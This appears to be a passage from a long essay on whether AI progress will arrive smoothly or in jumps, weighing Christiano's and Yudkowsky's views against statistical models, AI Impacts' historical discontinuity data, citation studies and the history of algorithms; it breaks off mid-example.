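According to the Technology X objection, most new ideas probably don't produce a jump in the record. It divides progress into qualitatively new ideas and incremental improvements, though the two shade into each other. Turning a new idea into something useful takes a lot of detailed work, so the first version is probably only slightly better than the existing best. Progress is then faster than before, so the graph bends where the new idea arrived but has no step.

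On this view, a forecaster can't safely extend a trend past the next big idea. Ideas may also produce much of a field's progress even though its record never jumps. Christiano said this broadly fit his expectations, except that he thinks a new method usually starts out worse than the old one.

The two of them can agree about next year and still disagree about the next ten. If an idea that changes the trend has a 10 per cent chance of arriving each year, someone who extends the trend by one year will be right nine times in ten. But the chance that no such idea arrives in ten years is only 35 per cent. The objector thought a successor to deep learning was unlikely to emerge in any particular year, but he wouldn't find it very surprising within a decade. Christiano also thought AI might well look fairly different within 20 years, but was unlikely to within five.

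How much warning a bend gives depends on how quickly an idea becomes a working system. The objector described a scale of maturity from a theoretical idea, through a proof of concept and a laboratory record, to a commercial product. Yudkowsky likewise expected laboratory prototypes to be far ahead of anything on sale. If a prototype can already be dangerous, anyone watching products and revenue would notice the danger too late.

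The objector thought software moves along this scale faster than most technologies because processors and operating systems handle so many of the details. An AI that acts on its own might not even need a user interface or a connection to other software. But he also said the delay could be longer, because the first version might be extremely slow and need a lot of work to speed up.

Another commenter doubted that new ideas usually change the rate of progress. He recalled the chip designer Jim Keller describing Moore's law, the regular growth in the number of transistors on a chip, as a series of S-shaped curves. Each technique brings gains for a while, then levels off, and engineers have to find another. A field like that needs new ideas just to stay on its existing trend. This was the commenter's impression, and he had no data on how often new ideas change the rate.

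### Horses and automobiles

The argument about warning signs was most concrete when it turned to transport. Christiano had remarked that nobody invests in making better cheetahs. A commenter replied that people had done something similar for thousands of years by breeding horses for speed, which mattered in war and trade as well as in racing. He said the best quarter horses now reach about 55 miles an hour, close to a cheetah's 60 or so, and that breeders had made horses perhaps 25% faster since the mid-nineteenth century.

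Then cars and aeroplanes far surpassed horses. An investor who, a century ago, extrapolated the steady progress of horse breeding and bought shares in buggy-whip makers would have done badly. The commenter concluded that Christiano was making the same mistake.

Christiano agreed that a faster-improving method often overtakes a slower one. But he thought cars had replaced horses slowly, with plenty of bad cars long before there were good ones. Another critic answered that the bad cars had attracted little attention and done basically nothing for a long time, until they became good enough and took over. The critic argued that the takeover mattered much more to someone with money in horses than the fact that a historian could later find some early cars.

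They were largely describing the same events, but they disagreed about what an observer could have concluded from a bad car. Such a car was a useful warning only if most inventions that looked as bad and were improving as fast went on to succeed. Suppose an investor can see 20 such inventions, and only one will displace its rival. Each has a 5 per cent chance, so he can reasonably keep his horses. If measurements of their progress narrow the candidates to two, each has a 50 per cent chance, and he should start selling them.

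The critic thought that nobody can avoid this kind of surprise without specific knowledge of the new technology, because a graph of the economy contains no information about things nobody has discovered yet. He accepted that few new technologies come from nowhere and displace the competition, but argued that those few can have an outsized effect. Neither he nor Christiano gave figures for cars, such as how fast they were improving or how much people were investing in them, so the example doesn't settle the dispute.

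### Questions that evidence could answer

Both sides accept that bad versions usually come before good ones and that new methods regularly overtake old ones. They disagree on the following questions, most of which people could investigate with historical records or experiments.

1. When a new method takes the record on a task that people already cared about, how far ahead of the old trend is its first public result? Christiano expects most such results to be close to the trend. A fair test would choose the tasks before looking at their histories.
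2. How many people were working on the winning method two or three years before it won? Christiano expects that in a large field it had already attracted a significant fraction of the investment that went to the old method. Yudkowsky thinks it may have attracted very little.
3. How much of the final performance remains if researchers take a successful system and remove one of its important ideas? If removing any one of them usually destroys most of the performance, Yudkowsky is right that nearly complete systems can be nearly useless. If performance falls only a little each time, Christiano's expectation of valuable predecessors looks better.
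4. Do new ideas usually make a field improve faster, or do they mostly keep an existing trend from slowing down?
5. Of all the methods that started out worse and were improving quickly, what share went on to overtake their rivals, and how many years earlier could someone have predicted it from the measurements available at the time?
6. Does a mediocre version of the decisive AI technology make research noticeably faster years before a much more powerful version exists? Christiano thinks it does, and that investors will therefore crowd into the field. Yudkowsky thinks the interval could be much shorter, perhaps too short for the money to make a difference.

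## Whether more researchers make progress smoother

One participant in the November discussion suggested that a field's jumpiness depends on how lumpy its available discoveries are, meaning how much of the total progress comes from a few large advances, and on how much effort people put into finding them. If the available discoveries were the same, more people should make progress smoother, so AI would advance more evenly in a world of a trillion people. The participant considered it an open question whether there is enough effort to make AI progress smooth, given how lumpy the discoveries are.

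### An illustrative model

A small model shows how the two quantities interact. It is only an illustration, and its numbers don't come from data.

A field makes n independent improvements a year. Each multiplies performance by some factor, and its size is the logarithm of that factor, so sizes add. (A doubling followed by a tripling is a sixfold gain, and the logarithms of 2 and 3 add up to the logarithm of 6.)

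Suppose first that the sizes follow an exponential distribution, in which small improvements are common and very large ones are extremely rare. The largest of n improvements is then on average H_n = 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + ... + 1/n times the average size. To see why, imagine n alarm clocks that ring at random, each after one hour on average. On average, the first rings after 1/n hours, the next after another 1/(n − 1), and so on until the last, which takes another full hour. The year's total is n times the average size, so the largest improvement supplies H_n/n of it on average.

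Now suppose the sizes follow a Pareto distribution, which is heavy-tailed, meaning that rare, very large values make up a substantial share of the total. A lower shape parameter makes the tail heavier. With a shape parameter of 1.5, about one improvement in 160 is at least ten times the average size, compared with one in 22,000 under the exponential distribution.

| Distribution of sizes | Improvements a year | Largest as a share of the year's progress | Chance that one improvement equals an average year's progress |
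|---|---|---|---|
| Exponential | 4 | 52% | 7% |
| Exponential | 100 | 5% | effectively zero |
| Pareto, shape 1.5 | 4 | 58% | 9% |
| Pareto, shape 1.5 | 100 | 19% | 2% |

Each Pareto share is the expected largest improvement divided by the expected total. The average of the yearly shares is somewhat lower, because a few extraordinary years greatly raise the expected largest improvement.

More improvements make progress smoother in both cases, but much more slowly when the tail is heavy. Starting from 100 improvements a year, an exponential field needs about 230 to halve the share of the largest one, while the Pareto field needs 800. With a shape below 1, the share never shrinks towards zero. At a shape of 0.5, the total averages only about twice the largest improvement, even in an enormous field. (At exactly 1 the share does shrink, but only in proportion to the logarithm of n.)

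Two people can therefore agree that a field is crowded and still disagree about how surprising a jump would be. If improvement sizes are exponentially distributed, a jump worth a year's progress in a field with 100 improvements a year should make us doubt the model. If they follow the Pareto distribution, such a jump should happen about once in fifty years, and twenty such fields would have roughly a one-in-three chance of at least one in any given year.

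The largest improvement is bigger in a crowded field, but it is a smaller share of total progress because the total grows faster. If improvements average 2 per cent and their sizes are exponentially distributed, a field with four improvements a year advances by about 8 per cent, and its largest improvement is about 4 per cent. With a hundred improvements a year, the field advances about sevenfold, and the largest is about 11 per cent. If the sizes followed a Pareto distribution, the largest in the crowded field would be about 46 per cent. Crowding therefore makes jumps smaller when measured in years of past trend, but not when measured by the factor saved.

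All this assumes that a larger workforce finds more improvements of the same average size. If the easy ones have run out and each of the rest just takes more work, the number of improvements, n, hasn't risen and progress is no smoother.

### The sizes of real improvements

The participant who proposed the two quantities also expected progress to be smooth because it combines many separate draws, which pushes the total towards a normal distribution (a bell curve). This happens quickly if the distribution of draws has a thin tail. But a Pareto distribution with a shape parameter of 1.5 has infinite variance, so the standard central limit theorem doesn't apply.

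*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* combines experiments, theory and published estimates to reconstruct a 3,360-fold total saving in computing power from real improvements. Replacing the LSTM with an early Transformer accounts for a factor of 352, or 72 per cent of the total on a logarithmic scale. A better balance between model size and the amount of training data accounts for a further factor of 3.7. Together, the two changes account for 88 per cent of the total on the same scale.

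If the total had come from eight improvements (about as many as the researchers considered) with exponentially distributed sizes, the largest would have supplied 34 per cent of it on average. The measured 72 per cent looks more like the result of a heavy-tailed distribution. However, it is one case and depends on extrapolating small experiments to much larger budgets. The Transformer's saving also grew with computing power, so it did not have to arrive in one step.

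*Long-Horizon Autonomous Architecture Research with a Language-Model Agent* (2026) reports an even larger top share. An AI agent repeatedly proposed and tested changes to a program that classifies the small photographs in a benchmark called CIFAR-10. The score rose by 27 percentage points, and about four-fifths of that gain came from the first change the agent kept. Later adjustments to the training procedure often worked but added little, and in the final stage of that phase the agent tried many settings for almost no gain. The percentage-point scale exaggerates early gains, and the share also depends on how poor the starting program was. Still, the model assumes that improvements come from one fixed distribution, and these clearly didn't. They shrank as the easy ones ran out, even though a single agent did all the work, so progress in a mature field may be smooth partly because the field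 is mature, and not only because many researchers work in it.

The sizes of improvements don't always add, either. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* reports a 7.9-fold saving from combining changes whose separately measured savings multiply to 21.7-fold. On a logarithmic scale, the combination produced only two-thirds of the expected sum, presumably because some of the changes solved the same problem. A forecaster who adds up separately measured improvements can therefore overestimate progress.

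### A short lead and a large step

Crowding has a second effect, which people easily confuse with smoothing. It shortens the time for which one team is alone with an idea.

Suppose N teams are looking for the same idea, and each has a constant rate r per year of finding it. The first success comes after 1/(Nr) years on average. The remaining N − 1 teams each still have the same rate, so the next success comes an average of 1/((N − 1)r) years later. The table shows the results for an idea that would take a single team ten years to find on average and that makes training ten times more efficient.

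| Teams | Average wait for the first success | Average lead over the second team | Step in the record |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 5 years | 10 years | tenfold |
| 11 | 11 months | 1 year | tenfold |
| 101 | 5 weeks | 5 weeks | tenfold |

With 101 teams, nobody stays ahead for long, but the record still rises tenfold in one step. The lead matters if we want to know whether one laboratory could get far ahead of the rest of the world, but the step matters more to how surprised someone watching the benchmark would be.

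Having more researchers can make a jump smaller indirectly, because the field finds the idea earlier. If researchers had found the Transformer years earlier, when they had less computing power, its first result would probably have been less impressive. This supports Christiano's expectation that new methods in large fields appear before they work well. The argument doesn't apply to an idea that works equally well at every scale.

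Many discoverers and inventors have had only a short lead over others. In 1961 the sociologist Robert Merton argued that scientific discoveries are normally made by several people independently, and that many discoveries that seem to have had only one discoverer would have had a second if the first hadn't published. In 2012 the legal scholar Mark Lemley similarly argued that most famous inventions were made by several people at nearly the same time.

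We can't estimate how common such coincidences are from a list of them, because the list leaves out the discoveries that only one person made. A simple calculation shows that they should become more common as a field gets more crowded. If an average of one team would independently find each idea within some period, and the number varies randomly from idea to idea (as in a Poisson distribution), two or more teams find 42 per cent of the ideas that anyone finds. With three times as many teams, the figure is 84 per cent. Simultaneous discovery is evidence about the first team's lead, not about the size of the improvement, because two teams can find the same tenfold improvement in the same month.

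In practice, rivals often copy a published idea instead of rediscovering it, which shortens the lead further. They can't do this when the idea is secret. *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (2026) notes that a leading AI company may be able to keep its innovations from spreading by keeping an algorithm secret, using data that nobody else has, or developing methods that suit only its own combination of models, hardware and software. The paper's model assumes that all developers share improvements, but the paper acknowledges that smaller developers could catch up much more slowly if improvements aren't shared. Leaders can therefore have long leads even in a field with many researchers.

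### Copied approaches and saved-up releases

The number n in the model counts independent improvements, which may be far fewer than the number of teams. Suppose a hundred teams follow only four approaches, and all the teams following an approach succeed or fail together. If each approach yields one improvement a year, n is 4 rather than 100, so with exponentially distributed sizes the largest improvement supplies 52 per cent of the year's progress rather than 5 per cent. Someone who counts researchers would therefore expect much smoother progress than the field will produce.

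Laboratories can also create a step by saving up improvements. Suppose a crowded field makes a hundred equal improvements in a year, each worth less than four days of progress, and one laboratory makes twenty of them without telling anyone. When it releases them together, the record rises in one day by a fifth of the year's progress, or about ten weeks' worth.

Competition makes secrecy riskier. In the example with ten-year searches, a laboratory that keeps an idea to itself for six months has a 61 per cent chance that no rival has found it by then if it has ten rivals, but less than a 1 per cent chance if it has a hundred. A laboratory that wants credit for the discovery therefore has a strong reason to publish early in a crowded field, though it may prefer to keep quiet if publishing would let its competitors copy the method.

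Some bundling requires no secrecy. If a laboratory trains one very expensive model a year, all its improvements since the previous model appear in the same release. The steps then depend mainly on how often people train models, and hiring more researchers only puts more improvements into each step.

One commenter on the 2021 dispute thought that AlphaGo was an unusually effective combination of existing parts. Its main components, including neural networks and a method of searching possible moves, had appeared in public papers years before. On this account, a jump can happen without a large new idea, perhaps as soon as one team has the money, computing power and skill to combine published ideas.

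Another commenter accepted that a graph of playing strength inside DeepMind over four years would look continuous, but thought this made the claim of smooth progress useless. Computer Go had a 54-year history, and someone can nearly always find a group, a period and a measure that give a straight line. The remedy, as with the boundary of a field, is to choose the record in advance. If people choose the public record, which most outside forecasters can see, a release of saved-up improvements counts as a jump.

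### New ideas in very large fields

Adding researchers may increase the number of independent improvements very little if crowding makes it harder for new ideas to get attention. Chu and Evans (2021), in *Slowed canonical progress in large fields of science*, looked for this effect in about 90 million papers and 1.8 billion citations from 1960 to 2014. The database sorted the papers into 241 subjects, and they measured a field's size by the number of papers published in it in a year.

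They proposed two mechanisms. First, overloaded reviewers and readers judge each new paper by its relation to famous ones, which discourages authors from writing about anything that doesn't fit. Second, new ideas compete with each other. They compared this to dropping grains of sand on a pile. If the grains fall slowly, one can occasionally set off an avalanche across the whole pile, but if they fall quickly, many small avalanches interfere with each other and none spreads far.

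The citations matched their predictions. In electrical and electronic engineering, the most-cited 1 per cent of papers received 8.6 per cent of citations when the field published about 10,000 papers a year, and 16.7 per cent when it published 100,000. Across all fields, papers also became less disruptive, which roughly means that later authors were less likely to cite a paper without also citing the work it built on.

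| Papers published in a year | Share among the most disruptive | Implied number of such papers |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 8.8% | 88 |
| 10,000 | 3.6% | 360 |
| 100,000 | 0.6% | 600 |

The last column is a rough estimate, made by multiplying the study's estimated shares by the number of papers. By that estimate, a field with a hundred times as many papers produces about seven times as many highly disruptive ones. If big improvements come from such papers, the n for big improvements grows far more slowly than the field does. More researchers would still make progress smoother, but by much less than their number alone would lead us to expect.

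Chu and Evans also found that successful papers in large fields became famous suddenly. Their estimates imply that, for papers from 1980 that eventually joined the most-cited 0.1 per cent, the median time to get there was nine years in a field with 1,000 papers a year and less than a year in a field with 100,000. In that respect, larger fields changed more abruptly, which is the opposite of what one might expect from Christiano's argument that people in big fields notice a new method while it is still mediocre.

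However, citations measure attention, not performance. A method can improve every year without being cited, and a field can make rapid progress while citing the same old paper for decades. Chu and Evans give the example of molecular biology, where a 1976 article has been the most cited every year since 1982, although hardly anyone would call the field stagnant.

The effect of a field's size is also hard to separate from that of its age, since most fields grow as they get older. In *Supplementary Information for Slowed Canonical Progress in Large Fields of Science*, Chu and Evans compared the ranking of each field's fifty most-cited papers from one year to the next. In the main analysis, without adjustments, the rank correlation rose from 0.25 at 1,000 papers to 0.74 at 100,000, or roughly 0.25 for each tenfold increase. After they adjusted for the calendar year and for fixed differences between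 subjects, the increase fell by well over half, to 0.09, about the same as the effect of fifteen extra years. They say they cannot directly rule out age as the explanation.

Physics Today's *It’s all too much* (2021) and *Slowed canonical progress in large fields of science (PNAS)* (2021), a blog post about the study, both called the study's hypothesis plausible, but the blog post made an exception for tools that individual researchers or small laboratories can easily test, such as deep learning and the gene-editing method CRISPR. This exception matters for machine learning because a new method can attract attention by beating a benchmark, even if reviewers find it strange. But a method that needs years of work before it beats anything can't attract attention this way, and Yudkowsky thinks a large field can neglect such methods.

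### Hanson's evidence from citations

The economist Robin Hanson has argued for many years that innovation is not very lumpy. He and Yudkowsky debated this about a decade before AlphaGo Zero, a later version of AlphaGo that learned Go without human games. Hanson was mainly concerned with whether one team could get far ahead of everyone else. This could happen if AI progress came in unusually large lumps, but he expected the changes to spread across the world. In *How Lumpy AI Services?*, he repeats that a sudden takeover by one initially small system is unlikely because "innovation is rarely that lumpy".

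Hanson thinks research on innovation clearly shows that most of the value comes from many small innovations. He also draws evidence from citations. AI Impacts' *Conversation with Robin Hanson* summarises his view that academic progress, measured by citations, isn't lumpy in any field. In 2018 he proposed a test of whether machine learning is an exception. When researchers divide each paper's citations by the average for its discipline and year, the distribution is nearly the same in most disciplines. Hanson reasoned that a field with unusually lumpy progress should have unusually lumpy citations. He predicted that recent machine learning would look much like other fields, but did not report a result.

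The test works only if citations are roughly proportional to the size of an advance. Hanson noticed that they might instead depend only on a paper's rank within its field. The best paper of the year would then get the same share of citations whether it was slightly better than the second or a thousand times better, and all fields would have the same citation curve, however lumpy their progress was. He thought this would be a surprising coincidence, and suggested that data on the value of patents might be more relevant.

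*Lumpiness*, a wiki page about Hanson's use of the word, questions whether ordinary innovation is as smooth as he implies, since citations are often said to follow a power law, such as a Pareto distribution, and that could count as lumpy. As a rough comparison, the top 1 per cent of improvements would account for 5.6 per cent of the total if their sizes were exponentially distributed, and about 22 per cent if they followed a Pareto distribution with shape 1.5. In Chu and Evans's figures, the top 1 per cent of engineering papers received between 8.6 and 16.7 per cent of citations, which lies between the two. If citations even roughly measure the size of advances, Hanson is correct that most progress comes from outside the few largest, but the tail is still heavier than the exponential model assumes.

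*Lumpiness* makes the same point as Yudkowsky, that a small missing piece can produce a jump. A reader of Hanson's blog gave the first nuclear bomb as an example. Many small improvements each left the maximum yield at zero, but together they raised it to 22 kilotons. This breaks the model's assumption that the sizes of improvements add, which here makes the jump larger rather than smaller.

Yudkowsky cited AlphaGo Zero as evidence against Hanson. Hanson replied that one big advance shouldn't much change anyone's estimate of how big advances usually are, just as one big earthquake shouldn't much change their estimate for earthquakes. Two big advances in a row would be stronger evidence.

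Whether Hanson is right depends on how well people already know the distribution. Suppose someone gives equal odds to the exponential and Pareto models, then sees an improvement at least ten times the average size. If they had picked it at random, the odds would shift by about 134 to one towards the Pareto. If it was the largest of a thousand improvements, the shift would still be about 22 to one, because such an outlier is almost certain under the Pareto model and has about a 4 per cent chance under the exponential. Someone who already believed in the Pareto model would learn almost nothing. Hanson's comparison is reasonable for people who already expect occasional very large events, as earthquake researchers do, but a single large advance should greatly change the view of anyone who thought the tail was thin.

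### Crowding as a sign of smoothness

In the model, having more researchers makes progress smoother. One critic thought that smooth progress instead attracts researchers, because many people can contribute small improvements. The critic asked why a trillion people would make AI progress more continuous and not merely faster.

Suppose that half of all fields offer many small gains and the other half offer a few large ones. Crowds of researchers form in 80 per cent of the fields with small gains and 20 per cent of the fields with large ones. A crowded field then has an 80 per cent chance of being the smooth kind, even if crowds have no effect on progress. Christiano's rule would work well for predicting the record of a typical crowded field, but it would fail for predicting what happens when thousands of people move into a field with a few large gains.

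Both explanations can be partly true, and comparing large fields with small ones won't distinguish them. Chu and Evans faced a similar problem, since a productive set of core ideas may both help a field grow and keep the same papers at the top of its rankings. A better test would use fields that grew for reasons unrelated to the available improvements, for example because a government suddenly decided to fund them. After the funding arrives, the largest improvement should account for a smaller share of progress than before if crowding causes smoothness, but about the same share if crowding is only a sign of it.

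The objection also makes it important to know why people joined a field. Engineers who join because they see hundreds of small improvements to make are good evidence that such improvements exist. Investors hoping for one enormous success are much weaker evidence, since they would also fund a search with a few large prizes. Christiano expects high stakes to attract this speculative money to AI. To the extent that he is right, the number of people in AI is weaker evidence of which kind of field it is, and his case depends more on whether the extra people make the steps smaller.

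## Jumps in past technologies and in classical algorithms

AI Impacts made the largest attempt to check Christiano's appeal to the historical record, searching for jumps in technologies from the pyramids to particle accelerators. Other researchers have traced the history of ordinary algorithms, such as those for sorting lists, factoring numbers or planning deliveries.

### How AI Impacts chose and measured its trends

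AI Impacts collected about ninety suggestions of technologies that might have seen a jump in progress by asking on Facebook and Quora, offering a bounty, and searching Google for pictures of abrupt graphs. The researchers then looked for measures with usable data, favouring those that seemed likely to contain a jump. They ended up with 38 trends in about 21 areas, and left around fifty suggestions unexamined or unfinished.

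The size of a jump depends on the curve the researchers assume for the earlier progress. In the example of a quantity that rises from 600 to 800, assuming that earlier growth was a steady percentage instead of a fixed amount a year shrinks the jump only from 95 years to about 81.

The difference can be much larger. The researchers assumed linear or exponential growth unless the data clearly showed otherwise. On that assumption, the *Great Eastern*, a nineteenth-century steamship about five times as heavy as any ship before it, was around 400 years ahead of the trend. But the Royal Navy ships they used for comparison had been growing faster than exponentially, on a curve that would have reached infinite size in the late 1860s. Against that curve, the *Great Eastern* was only 11 to 13 years early.

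The table shows how many jumps they found and how many of the largest were robust, meaning that the jump clearly broke an established trend.

| | Over ten years | Over a century | Over a century and robust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jumps found | 88 | 39 | 14 |
| Trends with at least one, out of 38 | 20 | 15 | 12 |

Ten events produced the 14 large robust jumps, since one event can break several records.

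AI Impacts describes these figures as a loose upper bound on how common jumps are in similar technologies. It went looking for jumps, so a random sample of trends would probably contain far fewer. But it followed some trends for only a limited period and may have missed jumps outside that period, so the bound isn't strict.

Large robust jumps contributed 14 per cent of progress on average, or 16 per cent on a logarithmic scale, but few trends were close to that average. Such jumps contributed none of the progress in 26 trends, and an average of 38 per cent in the trends that had any.

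These shares look similar to Christiano's guess that big jumps supply 10 per cent of log-scale progress in algorithms, but they support it only weakly. Hardly any of the 38 trends concern algorithms. AI Impacts' choice of trends also pushes its figure up, while the figure is pushed down because it counts only jumps worth at least a century of progress, and Christiano would count much smaller jumps as big. Nobody knows how far these two effects cancel out.

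### Ten events that were a century early

*Discontinuous progress in history* (Grace 2020) describes the ten events and their possible causes. In some cases, hardly anyone seems to have been trying to improve the measure that jumped. The Paris Gun, a German cannon of the First World War, fired shells about 25 miles into the air, when the previous known record was around one mile. The Germans wanted to frighten Parisians from 75 miles away and accepted a small payload and poor accuracy to get that range, with the height as a by-product. The ship *Great Eastern* apparently never filled its holds and ran at a loss for years, and by many measures nobody built a bigger ship for four decades. Such cases are weak evidence against Christiano's view.

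The first non-stop flight across the Atlantic is harder to dismiss. The *Daily Mail* had offered a large cash prize for it, and several teams were preparing to fly when John Alcock and Arthur Brown succeeded in 1919. They crossed about four times as fast as the fastest liner. AI Impacts counts this as a jump equal to 351 years of progress at the previous rate in the speed of delivering a military payload.

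Grace explains this jump by a threshold. The Wright brothers' 1903 aeroplane had a top speed of about 30 miles an hour, roughly what the fastest liners averaged in 1909. If it had been able to cross the ocean, it would have been only about six years ahead of the liners. But aeroplanes couldn't make the crossing until they could fly some 1,600 miles, and they got faster throughout the sixteen years it took to reach that range. By the time one could cross, it was far faster than the existing record. This resembles Christiano's crossing curves, except that aeroplanes could not compete when the curves crossed, however many people were interested in them.

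The intercontinental missile passed a similar threshold in 1957, cutting the time to send a weapon from Moscow to New York from about 14 hours to 24 minutes. That was about 500 years of progress at the previous rate. A projectile that is unpowered for most of its flight has to travel at roughly 7,000 knots to cross the Atlantic, so the first one to make it was bound to break the record by a huge margin. Grace points out that someone following the speed of rockets could have predicted the jump.

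The first transatlantic telegraph, in 1858, shows that the size of a jump can depend on how it is measured. The telegraph took 16 hours to send 98 words, while the fastest ships took over a week to carry a message of any length. AI Impacts calculates that, for a 140-character message, the telegraph was a jump equal to 2,085 years of progress at the previous rate. Grace calculates that a ship was still faster for messages longer than about 1,400 words.

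### Bombs and superconductors

The power of explosives, relative to the same weight of TNT, rose from around 0.5 to 2 over about a thousand years. The first nuclear weapons reached about 4,500 in 1945, which AI Impacts counts as a jump of roughly 7,000 years of progress.

Neither AI Impacts nor Grace estimates how many people had been working on explosives. Many chemists and armies presumably wanted more powerful ones, so the field was probably crowded if we count everyone trying to improve explosives. It was almost empty until shortly before the Manhattan Project if we count only people working on fission bombs, because physicists had only recently discovered fission. The broader count is closer to what Christiano said he meant, and by that count the history of explosives looks like slow progress in a crowded field followed by an enormous jump.

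Two facts make the atomic bomb a less damaging counterexample. First, the Manhattan Project cost about $23 billion in 2018 money, which Grace presumes was a sharp increase over earlier spending on explosives research, and Christiano accepts that progress can jump when spending does. Second, the jump was in power per unit of weight. AI Impacts found no clear improvement in power per unit of cost, although it considers the evidence weak. Still, the project was funded only because physicists had already found a new source of energy, so the spending doesn't explain the whole jump.

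Superconductors carry electricity without resistance when they are cold enough. Researchers discovered the first in 1911, at 4.2 kelvin (degrees above absolute zero), and the record temperature then rose by about 0.4 kelvin a year. Physicists thought a 1957 theory ruled out superconductivity above about 30 kelvin. In 1986, researchers found a ceramic that superconducted at around that temperature, 26 years ahead of the trend. The following year, a related material, YBa2Cu3O7, superconducted at over 90 kelvin, another 140 years ahead.

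The order of these events doesn't fit well with the idea that more researchers make the steps smaller. The 1986 discovery won a Nobel Prize and started a rapid series of discoveries in similar materials, so presumably more people were searching in 1987, when the bigger jump came. They may have been making the easy gains in a new class of materials, and anyone who had heard about the first ceramic had some warning that the old trend might be over. At the rate AI Impacts calculates for the period after the change, 5.7 kelvin a year, the 1987 step would have taken about ten years.

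Grace counted 15 trends with a sharp change in their rate of progress, and in 14 of them at least one such change coincided with a jump. She suggests that someone who sees a jump should expect fast progress to continue. But the link between jumps and rate changes is partly a result of AI Impacts' rule for accepting a new trend, because the first points on a steeper slope can count as jumps.

### Which measures jump

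AI Impacts also sorted the trends by what they measured. A "feature" is something good that isn't the main purpose of the work, such as the size of a ship. A "performance proxy" is close to that purpose, such as the amount of cotton one person can clean in a day. "Technical" measures concern basic physical quantities, and "product" measures things people use.

| Type of measure | Trends | Trends with a jump | Jumps over ten years | Jumps over a century |
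|---|---|---|---|---|
| Product feature | 16 | 13 | 73 | 32 |
| Technical feature | 8 | 4 | 8 | 3 |
| Product performance proxy | 6 | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| Other categories | 8 | 1 | 5 | 4 |

This is the study's best evidence for Christiano. People presumably work harder on the main purpose of a product than on its incidental features, and the six trends closest to that purpose contained no jump of a century or more. But six trends is a small sample. If the 15 product trends with jumps were distributed at random among all 22, two or fewer would be among these six about 5 per cent of the time.

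The 73 jumps also include many near-duplicates. Two measures of naval ship size account for 17 jumps, and four overlapping measures of the height of buildings and other structures account for 20 to 32. Even without those six trends, product features would average at least two jumps each, compared with a third of a jump for performance proxies.

Trends with a regular shape were less likely to contain jumps. All ten trends that the researchers treated as linear at some times and exponential at others had jumps, compared with about half of the 20 that kept one shape. Christiano's claim applies only where progress has been steady, so this difference seems to support it. However, the researchers classified the shapes using data that included the jumps, and a jump can make a trend look irregular. A fair test would classify each trend using only the records from before the jump.

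The measures with no ten-year jumps include telecommunications capacity from 1840 to 2015, three measures of particle accelerator performance, and the study's two AI trends, chess ratings and image recognition. Grace says she had not yet answered whether jumps are rarer when people put more effort directly into improving a measure.

### Fifty technologies from a list

Nuño Sempere, a forecaster, took 50 technologies from a Wikipedia list of histories of technology to avoid choosing them because they had jumped. The list's editors had presumably not been thinking about jumps. He concluded that 19 of the technologies had a discontinuity, 13 might have had one and 18 probably hadn't. He called 12 of the discontinuities big, which gives a base rate of 24 per cent for big discontinuities.

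This sample is better for estimating how common jumps are, but his measurements are much rougher. He mostly read each technology's Wikipedia article and used his judgement, and he suspected that his interest in discontinuities made him see too many. He also counted rapid development that took several steps. Radar, for example, improved gradually over a series of versions during the Second World War, but he called it a discontinuity because heavy government funding had made progress so fast.

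To compare his result with AI Impacts', Sempere guessed that a third of his 12 big cases would pass their test for a large robust jump, which would be 4 of the 50 technologies, or 8 per cent. A commenter found that AI Impacts had investigated 8 of the 50, and that Sempere had rated 7 of those as plausibly big. AI Impacts found large robust jumps in 3. If the same proportion held for all 12 big cases, about 5 of the 50 technologies would have such a jump, or 10 per cent.

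The commenter also suspected that broad categories such as robotics were more likely to contain a jump than narrow ones such as condoms, because they include more technologies. Sempere split his list into broad and narrow categories and found big discontinuities in 24 per cent of each group, although the broad group had more medium-sized ones.

Sempere thought AI Impacts' robustness requirement was too strict because it can exclude real jumps with poor records. AI Impacts does not count the fall in book prices after the invention of the printing press as a large robust jump, because it could not establish the earlier trend well enough. Another critic repeated a commenter's objection about hindsight in computer Go, asking whether progress in large ships had seemed continuous to the Aztecs. It presumably had not, but only because they could not see European shipyards, so their surprise is poor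 evidence of how large the steps in those shipyards were.

The trends AI Impacts studied averaged about 0.001 large robust jumps a year each, and Sempere's rough estimate for an arbitrary technology was similar. At that rate, someone who followed twenty technologies for ten years would have an 18 per cent chance of seeing at least one. The agreement is limited evidence for the rate, because Sempere's estimate depends on his guess of a third.

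### Smooth averages in six areas of algorithms

In *Algorithmic Progress in Six Domains*, Grace (2013) examined logic problems, board games, the factoring of large numbers, physics simulation, operations research (the mathematics of planning) and machine learning. She found that improvements tended to be incremental and formed a relatively smooth curve on a scale of years. In chess, however, virtually all the progress after 2006 seemed to come in one jump in 2008, when a new version of the program Rybka took the lead.

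Some of the smoothness comes from averaging. Grace compared the best times on 189 problems that appeared in two consecutive contests for SAT solvers, which are programs that solve logic problems. The average problem took 35 per cent less time after two years. But the reductions for individual problems were spread almost evenly between zero and nearly 100 per cent, and a few problems took much longer than before.

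The time needed to solve a single problem can fall far more suddenly than the average across problems. João Marques-Silva, a researcher in the field, reported a problem that took about 1,800 seconds to solve in 1994 and 0.11 seconds in 1996, which is about 16,000 times faster. He chose his examples to show how fast the field had moved, and it isn't clear what hardware he used, so they aren't evidence of typical progress. But they show that a company with one important problem may see a large speedup in a year when the average across all problems hardly changes.

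*A Time Leap Challenge for SAT-Solving* (2020) compared the effects of software and hardware by running modern solvers on 20-year-old computers and 20-year-old solvers on modern computers. It found that better algorithms had contributed at least as much as better machines. The comparison is good evidence about the total gain, but it covers only two end points, so it can't show whether the gain came from a few large jumps or many small improvements.

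Go programs are better evidence of how the number of researchers affects progress. Grace found that individuals, pairs or university groups wrote most of them, yet the programs improved by about one stone (the unit of handicap in Go) a year for three decades. Progress varied from year to year. In one series of matches against young human players, the handicap a program needed to win fell from 17 stones to 13 in a single year, and there was no progress in three other years. But the small field still produced a fairly steady long-run trend, so such a trend doesn't require a large workforce.

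### Rare, large steps in textbook algorithms

Sherry and Thompson found a very different record in *How Fast Do Algorithms Improve?* (2021). They used 57 textbooks and more than 1,137 research papers to trace 113 families of algorithms, where a family is all the algorithms that give exact solutions to the same problem. They counted a new algorithm as an improvement only if its worst-case number of steps grew more slowly with the size of the problem than that of earlier algorithms.

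By that standard, families averaged 1.44 improvements after their first algorithm. About half the families improved little or not at all, while 14 per cent improved by an average of more than 1,000 per cent a year, typically because a later algorithm avoided the first one's exponential growth in steps as the problem got larger. Sherry and Thompson contrast the smooth progress of computer chips with the large but infrequent improvements in algorithms.

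One of their examples is finding the stretch of a list of numbers with the largest sum, which is useful in genetics. For a list of a million numbers, the steps were as follows.
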